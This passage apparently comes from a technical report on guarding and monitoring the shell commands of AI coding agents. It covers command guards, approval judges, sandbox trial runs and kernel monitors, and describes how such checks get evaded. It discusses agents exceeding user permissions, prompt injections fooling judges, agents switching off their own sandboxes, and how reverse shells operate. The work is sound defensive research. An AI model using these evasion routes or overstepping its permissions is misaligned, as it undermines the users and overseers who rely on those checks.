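| Prompts that urge persistence | Remove only those sentences | The agent reports the obstacle more often |
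| Reward during training | Compare versions of the model from before and after training | The later version breaks the rules more often |
| Misconfigured scope | Correct the permissions and describe them accurately | The agent stays within them |

Someone who runs agents but does not train them can address the first, second and fourth conditions by adding a way to report failure, rewriting the prompt and correcting the permissions. They have to rely on the developer for the third.

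### When the attacker brings the agent

An agent's commands can also appear on a machine whose owner does not use an agent. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, on a server open to the internet. The attacker then collected cloud credentials, used them to obtain an SSH key and logged in to a second server. From there, the attacker copied an internal database in less than two minutes, using eight short SSH sessions.

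Clark argues from four signs that a language model composed the later commands as the attack went on. The commands tried to read a table that did not exist in the application they seemed to be written for, as if the author had guessed. One block began with a note in Chinese about seeing what else was possible, which looks like a planning remark. The commands limited and divided their output in ways that would help a program read it. They also reused passwords and names from earlier output.

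This inference is reasonable but not certain, because Sysdig saw only the commands, not the system that wrote them. A person could have written some of them beforehand with a model's help. The account also contains timing errors. It puts the whole attack at under an hour, but its own timeline runs for more than 68 minutes. It puts the gap between collecting the credentials and first using them at four minutes, but the timeline shows about an hour.

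The attacker in this case was the agent's user, so the intrusion can be explained without a planted instruction or the agent's own initiative. The victim had no record of the prompt, no permission rules that applied to the agent and no harness log. Its only evidence was the commands that arrived through the notebook server and SSH, under the organisation's own accounts and keys.

Clark's signs help show that an agent wrote a command, but not that the command is malicious. A developer's own coding agent also limits its output and reuses what it has just read. The signs are a good reason to investigate on a server where nobody runs an agent, but they may appear all day on a developer's laptop.

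## Checking a command before it runs

A command guard checks a command before the shell runs it, so blocking a harmful command prevents the damage. But the guard often has little more than one line of text to judge, and users may turn it off if it blocks too many harmless commands.

### Four kinds of guard

| Guard | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Words and symbols in the command | Wording that the rules do not anticipate |
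| Parsed structure | Programs, arguments, file paths and the links between commands | The purpose of the command, and lines that the parser and the shell interpret differently |
| Model as judge | The command, and sometimes the user's request and earlier steps | Actions that go slightly beyond what the user permitted |
| Combination | All of the above, with a model only for unclear cases | Commands that a rule wrongly treats as clear |

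Pattern rules are fast, and an administrator can see which rule matched, but they are hard to write well. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, compares two commands that open a connection through the same shell feature. One attaches a shell to the connection, while the other only checks whether a port is open. An engineer can narrow a rule that flags both so that it no longer flags the port check, but the narrower rule misses another form of reverse shell.

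A parser splits the line into its parts, much as the shell does. The guard can then tell whether the name of a file-deleting program is being run as a command or only appears in a search term. Someone still has to decide which structures to block, and the parser has to interpret the line the same way the shell does. *CARE* cites a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93 that let rewritten commands pass a check meant to allow only commands that read data.

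A model that checks commands can recognise a dangerous one that no rule covers. If it is also given the user's request, it can consider whether the user asked for the action. Checking with a model takes longer than matching a pattern, and text planted by an attacker may mislead the checking model as well as the agent.

All four kinds have trouble with a command that runs a script, because the command usually contains the script's name and not its contents.

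### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* describes a combined guard of the same name. It receives one command at a time and enough file system information to identify the files the command refers to. It does not receive the user's request or the conversation.

CARE first normalises the command by removing outer wrappers and undoing common kinds of disguise, without running anything. It then calculates four scores between 0 and 1.

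- *Meaning* depends mainly on the type of program. Reading files scores 0, downloading 0.40, starting another shell 0.60 and changing privileges 0.75. Risky options can raise the score.
- *Path* depends on which files the command uses and how. Reading an ordinary system setting scores 0.10 and changing it 0.70. Private keys score at least 0.85 even if the command only reads them.
- *Pattern* comes from 139 rules. CARE multiplies each matching rule's confidence by a weight for its source, which is 1.00 for ATT&CK, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the researchers' own rules, and keeps the highest result.
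- *Structure* reflects how the parts of the command fit together. Sending output straight into a program that will execute it scores 1.00, while an ordinary pipe scores 0.05.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between is unclear. Each type of evidence can add at most 0.30 to the score, so no single type is enough to block a command.

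CARE blocks an unclear command at once if the command strongly matches a rule from a public catalogue, if it writes to a protected path or accesses a secret, or if its meaning score is at least 0.70 and its class is on a high-risk list. CARE sends the remaining unclear commands to a model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to block when in doubt.

The table applies the formula to four commands. The last three are the paper's own examples.

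| Command | Meaning | Path | Pattern | Structure | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sudo command | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | Unclear, then apparently blocked by the high-risk rule |
| Copying a finished build to another machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Unclear, then allowed by the model |
| Setting a script to start when the shell exits | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | Unclear, then blocked by the model |
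| Disguised deletion of system logs | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.975 | Blocked |

For the sudo command, the only evidence is the type of program, so the total is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. That is in the unclear range, but 0.75 is above the high-risk rule's limit of 0.70. The paper names the privilege class slightly differently in its table of scores and its high-risk list. If both names refer to the same class, CARE blocks the command without sending it to the model. The file copy has a higher total but goes to the model because none of the three rules applies to it.

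Under this reading, CARE would stop an agent from restarting a web server even if an administrator had written a sudo rule for exactly that task. Removing sudo from the command might not help, because the program that manages services on many Linux systems has a meaning score of 0.80 and belongs to another class that appears to be on the high-risk list. Organisations should test such a guard on the administrative commands their agents need before adopting it.

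### CARE's results on ordinary and hostile commands

The main test has 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. Of the dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of tests for ATT&CK techniques, 71 come from a benchmark for agents that run code, and 12 are well-known attacks that the researchers added. Most of the harmless commands come from a public collection that pairs shell commands with descriptions. To keep near-copies of tuning commands out of the test, the researchers put all commands from the same template in either the test or the tuning data.

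| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall on 34 permission commands | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 17.6% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 64.7% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 88.2% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without a model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 70.6% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 70.6% | 2.32 ms |

Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier that IBM did not build for shell commands, missed 39 dangerous commands and blocked 151 harmless ones. CARE missed 53 dangerous commands and blocked three harmless ones. Even with a false-alarm rate as low as CARE's, most alarms can be false if dangerous commands are rare.

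The 34 permission commands are the group closest to privilege escalation. CARE caught 24 of them and Granite Guardian caught 30. The group is small, and the paper describes the labels as approximate.

False positives matter more when a task takes several steps. In 300 harmless tasks of up to five turns each, the model judge blocked 176 commands and CARE blocked four. Agents completed 65 per cent of the tasks with CARE, the same as with no guard, but 58 per cent with the model judge.

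CARE's low false-positive rate depends heavily on the lower threshold. Reducing this threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised recall to 96.82 per cent, but also raised the false-positive rate to 23.10 per cent. The false-positive rate may have risen because, at 0.10, CARE treats unrecognised programs and plain downloads as suspicious. In the scoring table, an unrecognised program has a meaning score of 0.35, which gives it a total of at least 0.105, and a plain download has a total of at least 0.12.

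In the main test, 117 commands were unclear. The three rules blocked 94 of them. The model reviewed the other 23 and allowed three, all harmless file copies. This cut false positives from six to three, though a change this small could be due to chance.

Referring commands to the model had the opposite effect in a test with hostile requests. A Qwen3-Coder-30B agent wrote 600 commands in response to prompts with harmful aims, and the researchers ran each command in a Docker container. They counted a command as harmful if it passed the guard and ran successfully. Without a guard, 74.83 per cent of the commands were counted as harmful. CARE without the model reduced this to 37.33 per cent, but adding the model raised it to 52.50 per cent. The model allowed 92 commands that the fixed rules would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully.

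*CARE* suggests a possible cause, which is that the same model wrote the commands and judged them, but does not repeat the test with a different judge. The measure also does not confirm that each successful command did damage, so it is better suited to comparing guards than to estimating harm. For an agent that reads untrusted content, the result favours the version without a model, although that version produces some extra false positives.

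CARE did less well with unfamiliar programs. One test used 69 commands from GTFOBins, involving programs that had not appeared in the data used to write CARE's rules. The published scores imply that CARE caught 41 of the commands and the model judge 61, with false-positive rates of 13 and 23 per cent. On 123 commands from public exploit code, simple text patterns caught 86 and CARE only 66. Such code often repeats the same destructive phrases, which text patterns can easily match.

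### What CARE's tests leave out

The paper divides its results into seven kinds of failure, such as exposed credentials and resource abuse, but gives no separate recall for remote shells, port scans or packet captures. The overall recall of 75.91 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many reverse shells CARE would catch.

CARE may be particularly weak at catching scans, because none of the seven families of pattern rules specifically covers network discovery. If a scanning program is missing from CARE's list of about 250 programs, its basic score of 0.105 is low enough for CARE to allow it. A network rule is a more dependable way to control scanning than this score.

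For the tests on unfamiliar commands, the researchers drew harmless examples from two pools and removed sudo from both, since they treated it as inherently dangerous. The false-positive rates in these tests therefore do not cover legitimate sudo commands, which CARE's scoring seems likely to block.

CARE also evaluates each command on its own. An agent might download a file, make it executable and run it in three separate commands, each of which is common in software development. The paper leaves such sequences outside its scope.

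### A four-layer guard for OpenClaw

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) put four checks between OpenClaw and its tools. An allowlist quickly approves familiar commands unless they use sensitive paths. A "semantic judge", which may use rules or an outside model, checks for hidden intent. A set of patterns covers known attack methods, and a sandbox check stops high-risk tools from working outside the permitted area.

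The guard combines the results into one of four risk levels. In the strict setting used for the test, a person has to approve any command rated medium risk or above. If nobody answers in time, the guard blocks the command.

The researchers tried 47 attacks on each of six models. Without the guard, DeepSeek V3.2 blocked eight of them and Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 39. The guard stopped one to eight more attacks per model, bringing the total share blocked to between 19 and 92 per cent. Most of the variation between models comes from their own refusals. Across all six models, the guard stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that the models failed to block, or about 12 per cent.

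The list of attacks includes a network scan, a search for setuid programs, a sudo command and a "reverse shell attempt", but the paper reports no separate result for any of them. The reverse shell example only opens a connection to the same machine and prints a message. It does not connect a shell's input or output to the socket, so it tests whether a guard can detect the connection more than whether the guard can detect a reverse shell. Momeni and colleagues label a similar local port check a false positive.

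Shan and colleagues did not test harmless commands, so they report no false-positive rate. *CARE* gives an indirect estimate by testing its own version of the four-layer design for shell commands. In the main test, that version had a recall of 57.27 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.30 per cent. It caught 16 of the 34 permission commands.

Shan and colleagues also leave tests with real human operators to future work, although the guard relies on a person to judge risky commands correctly.

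### Training a reverse-shell classifier on synthetic commands

Momeni and colleagues tested reverse shells separately. Their detector first flags anything that might be a reverse shell, using deliberately broad pattern rules. A small machine-learning model then removes most of the false positives.

Such a model needs many examples, and companies have few recorded attacks. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate them, using a framework called Simula:

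1. A security analyst describes the task and asks for two groups, reverse shells and harmless commands.
2. The framework builds a tree of techniques for each group, and a second model call looks for missing branches.
3. It picks a branch, invents several specific situations and has the model write a command for one of them.
4. A critic model judges whether the command is a plausible example of its label. It answers the question in both a positive and a negative form, and the framework discards the command if the answers do not both support the label.

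This method produced 10,000 reverse shells and 10,000 harmless commands in about 20 minutes. An expert spent several days collecting 70 reverse shells and 3,500 harmless commands by hand.

The test set came from a year of investigated alerts at Google and included harmless commands that closely resembled attacks. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 with the full synthetic set, 0.93 with only 1,000 synthetic examples and 0.88 with the expert's set. A simple model that counts short sequences of words did at least as well as more complex language models.

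An F1 of 0.95 on this set may not carry over to all reverse shells. The test commands came from alerts, so they probably don't include attacks that no existing detector had noticed. Still, the result is good evidence that generated examples can make up for a shortage of recorded attacks.

Retraining the detector daily on the results of analysts' investigations improved it further. On a year of distinct commands from Google's logs, a fixed version found 43 reverse shells and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained version found 53, including all 43, with only 30 false alarms. Each day in live use, the detector reduces about 250 billion log events to an average of 0.48 tickets for an analyst.

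The detector reads audit logs, so the command has already started by the time an alert appears. The classifier is small and works from the command's text, so a developer could try it in a guard that checks each command before it runs. The threshold would then need to reflect how much interruptions disrupt the agent's work. Momeni and colleagues did not test this use.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex

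*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic tested how carefully people review an agent's permission requests. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. In long sessions, after 50 or more earlier requests, testers refused about 5 per cent of these commands.

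Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model makes the decision, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in an unfamiliar test environment where a mistake would have done them little harm, so developers might be more careful with their own machines. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any guard that depends on frequent manual approval.

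Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this mode checks actions before they run. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project. Shell commands go to a model judge unless a narrow user rule already permits them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because these would let almost any command bypass the judge.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision and keeps most planted instructions away from the judge. However, the judge may not know where the agent found a name or address that the user never mentioned.

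The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information with more reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond the user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

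In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These errors matter especially for sudo and network scans, where permission often determines whether the action is acceptable.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, but it reviews fewer actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found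 a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three.

The companies report these error rates:

| Approval mode | Test | Dangerous cases caught | Other cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 83% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |
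| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | 90.3% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | 0.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because each company used its own cases. The 0.9 per cent for Codex is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer refused. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the figure is not quite a false-positive rate. The 99.3 per cent covers three types of attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers included other types, such as destructive deletion, it fell to 90.2 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses were not serious. Neither company gives separate figures for reverse shells, port scans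 or privilege escalation.

An outside test of auto mode found many more errors than Anthropic reported. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios that varied the risk and the number of objects an action could affect. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81.0 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the judge because the fixed rules had already allowed them. Among actions of the type the judge reviews, the miss rate was still 70.3 per cent. This account is second-hand and the test cases were deliberately difficult, so the results do not refute Anthropic's figures for everyday work. They suggest that those figures may be a poor guide when a request leaves the limits of the task unclear.

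Anthropic later reported that the miss rate on synthetic attacks had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent after a red-teaming exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without an approval mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09 per cent, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review was 19.03 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

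Both products stop the agent after repeated refusals, which gives it fewer chances to find a wording that the judge accepts. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it, and it never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox.

### Running the command in a sandbox first

None of these guards can judge a script reliably without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a project. Commands with identical text delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another, because of that project's build instructions.

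Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a copy of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with no network access, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any secrets that the command read.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task.
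5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

If a script contained a reverse shell, the report would show the attempted connection, its destination and the process that made it, even if there was no sign of it in the script's name. The remote party would not get a shell, because the container has no network access.

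The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including CARE and Claude Code's auto mode. One test had 102 tasks in which an apparently harmless tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a tool that did no damage. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the other systems. Caper blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless versions.

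On 682 tasks from SABER, a broader benchmark of harmful shell actions, the rate of harm was 6.7 per cent with Caper and 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with the others. SABER includes 74 tasks involving privilege escalation and 66 involving outbound network access. The researchers built the first test around harm that is not visible in the command's text, which favours Caper's approach. SABER has no such focus, so its results are better evidence of a general advantage. The researchers ran each task only once per system.

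Caper relies on the container for isolation. It can restore a file deleted inside the container, but it can't recall a message that has already left or reverse a change that another process has made on the host. An agent with access to the host's Docker socket could cause such a change. Blocking the network keeps messages from leaving but also prevents legitimate downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved package registries, but this would reopen a connection to the outside.

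A trial run also shows only what the command did on that occasion. A script may do nothing until a later date, or install something that starts when the developer next opens a terminal. Caper therefore instructs the model to look for delayed effects and not to treat a lack of observed network activity as proof of safety.

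## Watching processes and network connections while a command runs

A command guard may have only a script's name to check, and a trial run covers only what the script did that time. During the real run, a runtime monitor records the system calls made by the script and the programs it starts, even if the guard allowed the original command.

A reverse shell is usually already running by the time a monitor raises its alert, and someone then has to end it.

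Suppose an agent runs a project's test script in which an attacker has hidden a reverse shell. The tool call contains only the script's name, but a monitor might record these events:

| Process | Parent | User ID | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101, a shell | 3900, the harness | 1000 | Starts the test script |
| 4102, Python | 4101 | 1000 | Connects descriptor 3 to an outside address |
| 4102, Python | 4101 | 1000 | Copies descriptor 3 onto descriptors 0 and 1 |
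| 4102, now a shell | 4101 | 1000 | Replaces Python with a shell through execve |

Process 4102 keeps its ID when the shell replaces Python, so a rule can use that ID to link the network destination, the redirected file descriptors and the new program. The parent process IDs lead back to the harness, and the user ID shows that the shell has the developer's privileges, not root's.

### How a monitor collects events

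Falco, an open-source monitor hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, compares system events with written rules. Falco's *Kernel Events* explains that a driver inside the kernel collects system calls and passes them to the main program, which runs outside the kernel. The driver can be a kernel module or an eBPF probe. eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe.

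A busy machine makes many system calls. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Kernel Introspection from Linux to Windows*, most of the overhead of monitoring them comes from sending events out of the kernel and processing them there, so it helps to discard irrelevant events early. According to Falco, its workload grows with the number of system calls, and it can drop events. An agent compiling a large project may start thousands of programs in a few minutes, which could cause dropped events, so a gap in the record doesn't prove that nothing happened.

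The Linux audit system is an older source of the same information. An administrator lists the system calls to record, and the kernel sends a record of each matching call to a background program that writes the log. One call can produce several records, which the monitor has to combine using their shared event number.

Neither source covers what happens inside the model. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that a prompt injection takes effect where it isn't visible from the kernel, and that a monitor can detect only what the agent does afterwards. But one rule can cover many kinds of injection, since they may all end with the agent reading the same password file.

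### One rule for each pattern

These three rules are illustrations in plain words. An organisation would have to adjust them to its own machines.

| Pattern | Raise an alert when | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | A shell's standard input or output leads to a socket whose other end is on another machine | Services that start a shell for each connection; authorised security tests |
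| Network reconnaissance | A process descended from an agent opens a packet socket, or an agent's processes together fail to reach 25 different combinations of host and port in five minutes | Short captures during debugging; test suites whose servers have not started; network outages |
| Privilege escalation | A process descended from an agent runs as root, its parent does not, and the command is not on an approved list | Software installation that the user approved; new sudo rules missing from the list; setuid helper programs |

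The remote-shell rule has to check what the socket is connected to. Some programs communicate with their child processes through a pair of local sockets, and a rule that matched any socket would flag those harmless connections too.

For reconnaissance, the figure of 25 is Simple Scan's default for outside sources and is only a starting point. Unlike a network monitor, a monitor on the machine can match each failed connection to a process, so a defender could also run the sequential scan test on the agent's connections alone. Counting failures takes some care because many programs start a connection without waiting for the result, which the monitor can record only later. A half-open scan makes no ordinary connection call, but the scanner has to open a special socket to build its own packets.

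Trend Micro offers a ready-made rule for packet sockets in containers. Elastic's *Suspicious Network Tool Launched Inside A Container* instead detects when network tools start. A rule of this kind is easier to write, but an alert may mean only that a developer's agent checked one port.

The privilege rule misses an agent that controls the host through Docker, because the agent's user ID never changes. Elastic's *Unusual Process Connection to Docker or Containerd Socket* (2026) covers this route, using Linux audit records to raise an alert when a process that is not a known part of the container software connects to a Docker or containerd socket. An agent that builds containers for its user would trigger the alert regularly unless the administrator adds an exception. Elastic advises analysts to check the program, the user and the chain of parent processes, then look for new containers on the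 same host.

Datadog, another monitoring company, used to have a rule of this kind, called *Container breakout attempt using container management socket*. According to a notice on the rule, Datadog retired it in May 2026 in favour of one that combines several signs of an escape. Datadog describes the replacement as more accurate but gives no figures.

### When a shell's input is a network socket

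Alibaba Cloud's *Detect and handle reverse shell attacks* describes how a commercial product applies the remote-shell rule. Software on each server watches the file descriptors of running processes. If a shell's standard input, output or error stream is connected to a network socket, the product raises an alert at once. The alert shows the process, its arguments, its parent process and, where available, the remote address. An interactive shell running under a web server's account is a typical high-risk case.

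This check covers the simplest type of reverse shell, in which the shell holds the socket directly. In a more complicated type, the shell's input and output lead to a pipe or a pseudo-terminal, and another process passes the data on to the network. Sysdig's classification makes the same distinction. To detect the second type, the monitor has to follow the data from the shell through each intermediate process to the socket.

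Reverse shells that use a pseudo-terminal are particularly hard to detect, because their file descriptors look like those of a normal shell started by an SSH login, a terminal in a container or a program that keeps sessions open after the user disconnects. In such cases, Alibaba Cloud combines process and network logs and accepts a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms.

In a third type of reverse shell, a program receives text over a connection, runs it as a command and sends back the output, without keeping open a shell with redirected input. Alibaba Cloud looks for unusual sequences of commands and unusual parent processes, but says these programs resemble ordinary business scripts and are especially hard to detect.

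On a developer's machine, reverse shells resemble the agent, which receives instructions from the model's servers and runs them in short-lived shells. The main difference is where they connect, so a defender needs a list of the addresses that each approved agent normally uses. A baseline of normal commands helps less than it would on a web server, because the agent's commands change with every task.

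Alibaba Cloud says that no product can detect reverse shells with complete accuracy, and it gives no recall or false-positive rate with this description. The description is good evidence of which signals the product uses, but it doesn't show how many attacks the product would catch on a machine running many agents.

Many ways of controlling a machine remotely never connect a shell's input to a network socket:

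| Arrangement | Where a shell's input leads, if there is one | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| SSH login, directly or through a tunnel | Usually a pseudo-terminal | The SSH server's login record |
| Reverse tunnel to a database | No shell | The tunnel program and its outbound connection |
| Tunnel for a development environment | A local pseudo-terminal or pipe | The tunnel provider's domains and account settings |
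| Remote control feature of an agent product | The harness | The product's settings and account records |
| Agent that follows planted instructions | The harness | What the agent read, and its tool calls |

The signal also does not show which side opened the connection. A bind shell ends in the same state as a reverse shell, so a defender needs the earlier connection event to tell them apart.

Falco has separate rules for some of these gaps. One reports outbound SSH connections on unusual ports, which according to Falco could reveal reverse shells that run over SSH, but by default it covers only a few ports. Another reports SSH connections on the usual port to hosts outside an approved list. Falco's *Default Rules* warns that administrators must study their own network before using this second rule. Developers often fetch and upload code over SSH, so without an approved list an agent's routine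 work would raise frequent alerts.

### Tracing a process back to an agent

Two of the three rules apply only to processes descended from an agent, so the monitor has to know which process is the agent. Hernández and Lo Prete call this the first challenge, because the three agents they studied look quite different to the operating system:

- Claude Code runs as a program bundled with Bun, which executes JavaScript. Its location depends on how the user installed it.
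- Gemini CLI is a script that runs in Node.js, so the process list shows the same Node program that many unrelated applications use.
- Codex CLI is a separate program written in Rust, with its own file path.

Sysdig's researchers mapped each agent's installation paths and parent processes, and their rules apply the same checks to all three agents. One check detects an agent reading sensitive files, and another detects outside processes opening an agent's settings directory, which holds its access tokens. A third detects command-line options that switch off an agent's safety controls and raises an alert when the agent starts, before it has run any commands.

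Elastic relies more on process names. Its rule *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* checks whether the direct parent has a name such as "claude", "codex" or "gemini-cli", or is a Node process whose command line mentions certain AI frameworks. Checking the direct parent is often not enough, because the agent usually starts a shell, which starts everything else. Elastic's monitoring software therefore adds a list of the process's ancestors to each alert, using IDs that the system does not reuse.

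A rule that Elastic (2026) publishes under the name "Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant" uses this list in four steps:

1. It finds recent process starts in which the parent has the name of a known agent, or is a Node process running OpenClaw, and collects the parents' IDs.
2. It compares those IDs with the ancestors of every process that has raised an alert.
3. It groups the matching alerts by machine and by agent process.
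4. It raises a new, critical alert if a group contains at least two different detections.

Elastic's February 2026 version raised an alert for each match, except those from four excluded rules. The later version requires two detections and excludes nine rules, but Elastic labels its expected noise as medium even with these changes.

A simpler rule, Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent*, raises an alert when OpenClaw starts a shell, Python or one of several other common programs. It exempts some commands that list neighbouring machines on the local network, evidently because OpenClaw runs them routinely. Elastic labels the rule's noise as high, which is unsurprising because an agent starts a shell for most of its work. These labels are Elastic's own judgement, not measured false-positive rates.

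Attribution by lineage can fail in several ordinary ways:

- *The name does not match.* Elastic's four-step rule expects a process called "gemini-cli", but Sysdig found Gemini CLI running under Node. Unless an installation gives the process the expected name, the rule will miss it.
- *The agent has been quiet.* The rule searches the last nine minutes of records. If the agent started a server an hour ago and nothing since, an alert from one of the server's child processes has no recent agent ID to match.
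- *The log is too short.* Wasson (2025) notes that the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security logs, lets each product decide how many ancestors to report.
- *Another service starts the process.* A scheduler, the Docker daemon or an SSH server on a second machine becomes the parent, and the agent disappears from the chain.

Process lineage can also cause a developer's command to be mistaken for an agent's. Elastic's list of agents includes Cursor and Zed, which are code editors with built-in terminals. A command that the developer types in such a terminal may have the editor as its ancestor, just like a command from the agent. The lineage then identifies the editor, but not whether the developer or the agent chose the command.

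Elastic Security Labs says that every stage of the Hugging Face breach maps to rules the company already ships. This comparison, made after the breach, doesn't show whether the rules would have raised alerts in time or how many alerts they would raise on harmless work.

### Falco at the system-call level and Prempti at the tool call

A monitor that gets its information from the harness doesn't have to infer which agent made a tool call. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental project, announced on 12 May, that applies Falco's rules to tool calls in the harness. A hook, a small program that the harness runs before each tool call, sends the call to Falco's rule engine, which returns a verdict to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the call is denied, the agent receives an explanation that it can pass on.

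Prempti can also run in a monitoring mode that records rule matches without blocking anything. Blocking is the default, but CNCF recommends starting in monitoring mode to learn what the agent normally does. The supplied rules include ones for reverse shells, credential theft, access to sensitive files and attempts to disable the agent's own sandbox.

| | Falco on system calls | Prempti |
|---|---|---|
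| What it examines | System calls from processes on the machine | The tool call as the agent states it |
| When | While the command runs | Before the command runs |
| Response | Alert | Allow, deny or ask |
| Programs that a script starts | Included | Not included |
| Identity of the agent | Inferred from process lineage | Known from the hook |
| Where it runs | In the Linux kernel, with a program outside it | Under the user's account, without root |
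| Systems | Linux | Linux, macOS and Windows, at first only with Claude Code |

Grasso acknowledges Prempti's main limit in *Introducing Prempti*, the Falco project's own announcement. If an agent writes, compiles and runs a program, Prempti records the compile command and the name of the finished program, but not what the program does. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel driver for recording that.

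Prempti's rules for shell commands also depend on the command's wording. The project's example rule searches for particular strings to block commands that feed text straight into a shell. Grasso's version lists three strings, and CNCF's lists seven. A rule on system calls would not need a list of strings, but it could respond only after the shell had started.

Hernández and Lo Prete object more broadly to controls at this level, because an agent's built-in sandbox runs with the same rights as the agent, so a manipulated agent may be able to switch it off. The same argument applies to Prempti, which runs under the user's account. Grasso concedes that a determined agent could find a path that the hook does not cover, and describes Prempti as a complement to sandboxing. A kernel monitor is better protected, at least until the agent gains root.

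CNCF and Grasso both describe a demonstration in which Prempti blocked a read from one protected location and a write to another. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but neither account reports how often the rules miss an attack or interrupt harmless work.

The two records are most useful together, because a tool call shows what the agent asked for and in which session, and the system calls show what followed. Elastic's security team also collects tool calls, and Elastic Security Labs describes how the company logged 13 million of them through hooks in Cursor.

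### Elastic's tunnel case of July 2026

Elastic describes a case on a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in regular use. A monitor recorded a lot of activity, but the purpose of that activity remained unclear. Alerts began three days before the session that attracted the most attention.

| Date | What the monitor recorded | How Elastic interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Malware alerts on tunnel and VPN programs, and alerts about discovery commands | VPN programs often cause such alerts without being malicious |
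| 21 July | A Python script, started from a shell, contacted an analytics service. An ordinary file utility touched Claude Code's stored project memory | The script apparently requested data and did not send any out. The agent may have updated its own memory |
| 22 July | A sharp rise in alerts about programs started by AI tools | Often harmless, but useful for timing |
| 23 July | Logins to tunnel addresses, a new tunnel, background programs to maintain it, and a malware alert on a second tunnel program | Serious enough to investigate, whatever the purpose |

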